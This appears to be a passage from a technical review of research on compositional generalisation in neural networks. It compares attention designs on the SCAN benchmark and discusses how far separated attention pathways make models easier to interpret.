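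### When the weights ignore the content

A network can also use *location-based* attention, where the weights depend only on the decoder's state and not on the encoder's vectors. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) compares this with content-based attention on the task of turning statements into questions.

The training sentences fitted two rules, moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" distinguishes the rules, because the correct question begins with "Do" and the simpler rule gives "Don't". The figures show how often the networks chose the correct auxiliary, as medians over 100 runs:

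| Recurrent unit | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 78% | 17% |
| Simple recurrent unit | 43% | 64% |
| LSTM | 5% | 1% |

The same change made GRU networks far better and simple recurrent networks worse, so results from one type of recurrent network don't reliably predict how a separate pathway will affect another. Even the GRU did worse on ordinary test sentences, reproducing only 77% of them exactly with location-based attention, compared with 100% with content-based attention.

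### SCAN since 2019

*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that MIRAGE reached 99.59% accuracy on SCAN and was nearly perfect on every split. MIRAGE trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN commands and had a library of SCAN schemas available during the test. Ordinary transformers trained on SCAN did well on the simple split but failed on longer outputs and new templates.

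Other recent results also fall well short of a solution. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025), a transformer with "pseudo-constructions", which capture reusable patterns in the commands, beat a plain transformer but scored only 47.8% on add-jump and 20.4% on "around right". *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that accuracy on the length split declined once outputs exceeded about 26 actions, with both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning did better.

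Models without a context-free content stream still tend to fail the harder splits when they learn from SCAN alone. This doesn't show that they need such a stream, since MIRAGE had different training data and additional information. The results also don't cover large general-purpose models given a few examples in a prompt, which may do much better.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, suggest why ordinary networks struggle. They froze trained networks and learned masks to find which weights each subtask needed. On SCAN, both LSTMs and transformers used special weights for certain combinations of commands, even though those combinations followed the same rules as the rest.

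In a simpler test, Csordás and colleagues had networks add two separate pairs of numbers, and the networks learned addition twice. Removing the weights needed for one sum left the accuracy on the other at 92% to 100%. They propose that ordinary networks don't tend to separate moving information from transforming it, so they relearn an operation instead of sending new inputs to it. This is plausible but can't be true of every task, because the networks that Aitken and colleagues studied put position and content in separate directions when they learned to replace letters.

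### Separate routing in transformers

A standard transformer head always retrieves with the same value matrix. If one head finds objects by colour and reports their shape, and another finds them by shape and reports their location, the model can't combine the first head's search with the second head's retrieval. *Compositional Attention* (Mittal, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) uses a second softmax to select a value matrix for each search from a shared set. This separates search from retrieval, although keys and values still come from the same residual stream.

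They tested the design on SCAN with different limits on the length of the training outputs. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, and both designs had eight searches:

| Longest output in training | Standard transformer | 1 shared value matrix | 2 shared | 8 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 26 actions | 11 | 34 | 27 | 18 |
| 27 actions | 22 | 38 | 49 | 30 |
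| 30 actions | 5 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

The separate pathway gave no useful gain at the usual limit of 22. At 27, the best version more than doubled the standard transformer's accuracy, though results varied by up to 18 points between runs.

Flexible pairing can't fully explain these gains. The version with only one value matrix performed best at 26 actions, even though its second softmax had only one option to select. Sharing one value matrix across all searches may help by limiting what the model can memorise.

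In *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2024) instead separate the retrieved information by adding *relational heads* to the standard ones. A relational head computes its attention weights in the usual way, but it retrieves a set of comparisons between the attending token and the attended token, rather than the attended token's features. It computes these comparisons with query and key matrices separate from those it uses for the attention weights. It also retrieves a symbol that identifies the attended token, such as a vector for its position.

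Altabaa and Lafferty's model needed fewer examples than a standard transformer to learn visual tasks such as recognising whether two patterns match. These tests measured how much data the model needed to do well on held-out examples, so they don't show whether the model is more robust to systematic changes in the inputs.

In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) trained similar language models on 10 million words and tested them on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The best model with relational heads ranked the grammatical sentence higher in 70.66% of pairs, against 68.16% for the best standard transformer. The gains were largest for structural rules such as subject-verb agreement.

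With 12 heads in total, accuracy was highest when six were relational, but overall it declined as the relational share rose. Brasoveanu and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of model differed in their feed-forward layers and starting weights, so the 2.5 points can't all be credited to the relational heads.

### What separation makes easier to read

Lopyrev's 20 attention units were few enough to catalogue, whereas Russin and colleagues' design makes the content easier to read. Their output layer is linear, so the score of action $a$, before the final softmax, is

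$$z_a = b_a + \sum_j \alpha_j\, (w_a^\top m_j)$$

where $m_j$ is the context-free vector of word $j$, $w_a$ holds the output weights for the action and $b_a$ is a constant. The product $w_a^\top m_j$ depends only on the word and the action. SCAN has 13 words and 6 actions, so a table of 78 numbers describes what each word contributes to each action (apart from the marker that ends a sequence).

But a separate pathway is easier to inspect unit by unit only if it is also small. In Russin and colleagues' model, all the grammar has to be in the attention stream, which is much larger than Lopyrev's. Its score is a dot product over 400 units, and they don't describe what any of those units respond to. They show attention maps for a few commands, including a failure in which the network attended to the wrong words.

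None of these studies measured whether people understand a separated network better. Altabaa and Lafferty show one relation in which "model" matches "state", "machine" and "mathematical", but they report no counts and leave a mechanistic study for later. Mittal and colleagues have somewhat better evidence, because they built an artificial task in which they knew the correct retrieval for each search. Their model's choices matched the correct retrievals, but they tested this only on that task.

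### How content gets into the attention pathway

Korrel and colleagues used attention maps to find the cause of most of seq2attn's errors on SCAN. When the correct action was a right turn, the network often attended to "around" and produced LTURN. In training, "around" had appeared only before "left", so attending to either word worked equally well for a left turn. When the network attended to "right" instead, it produced the correct action.

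The same example shows how a separate pathway can carry content. The attention stream never sent a vector to the output, but it still determined which way to turn by selecting which word to retrieve. Selecting one of four words can convey up to two bits at each step, and a mixture of weights can convey more. The separation limits how the attention stream can affect the output, but not what information about the words it can hold. Russin and colleagues' weak results on "around right" and "opposite right" may have the same cause, since "right" was also missing from those phrases in training.

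The vector for "around" has come to represent "left", so a reader of the attention map could easily misinterpret weight on that word as a sign that the network is computing how to go around something.

Content can also leak into the attention stream through the network's layers. In a single-layer version of Russin and colleagues' recurrent stream, the vector that sets a word's attention score leaves out that word, but their best network has two layers. In a standard two-layer bidirectional network, the second layer receives both directions of the first, so its forward state at the previous word already contains information about the next word. If they stacked the layers this way, the attention stream could use the identity of every word it scores.

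### Which pathway decides the output

Even without leakage, the readable pathway may not determine the answer. In Russin and colleagues' second variant, the output layer receives both the content vectors and the average from the attention stream. They suggest that the network made little use of the average, but they didn't test this. A researcher could hold the attention weights fixed and replace the content vector of "jump" with that of "walk". If the output changes from JUMP to WALK, the content stream determines the action, and if it stays JUMP, the information comes from somewhere else.

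Transformers with relational heads need a similar check. They also have standard heads, so a relation that looks meaningful in a picture may have little effect on the model's predictions. Removing the relational heads' outputs, and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of standard heads, would show how much the predictions depend on the relational heads.

In Lopyrev's split network, 550 of the decoder's units also reach the output without passing through attention. If these units encode predictions of the next word, as the decoder's state did in his original network, fully understanding the 50 attention units might explain where the network attends but not which word it outputs.
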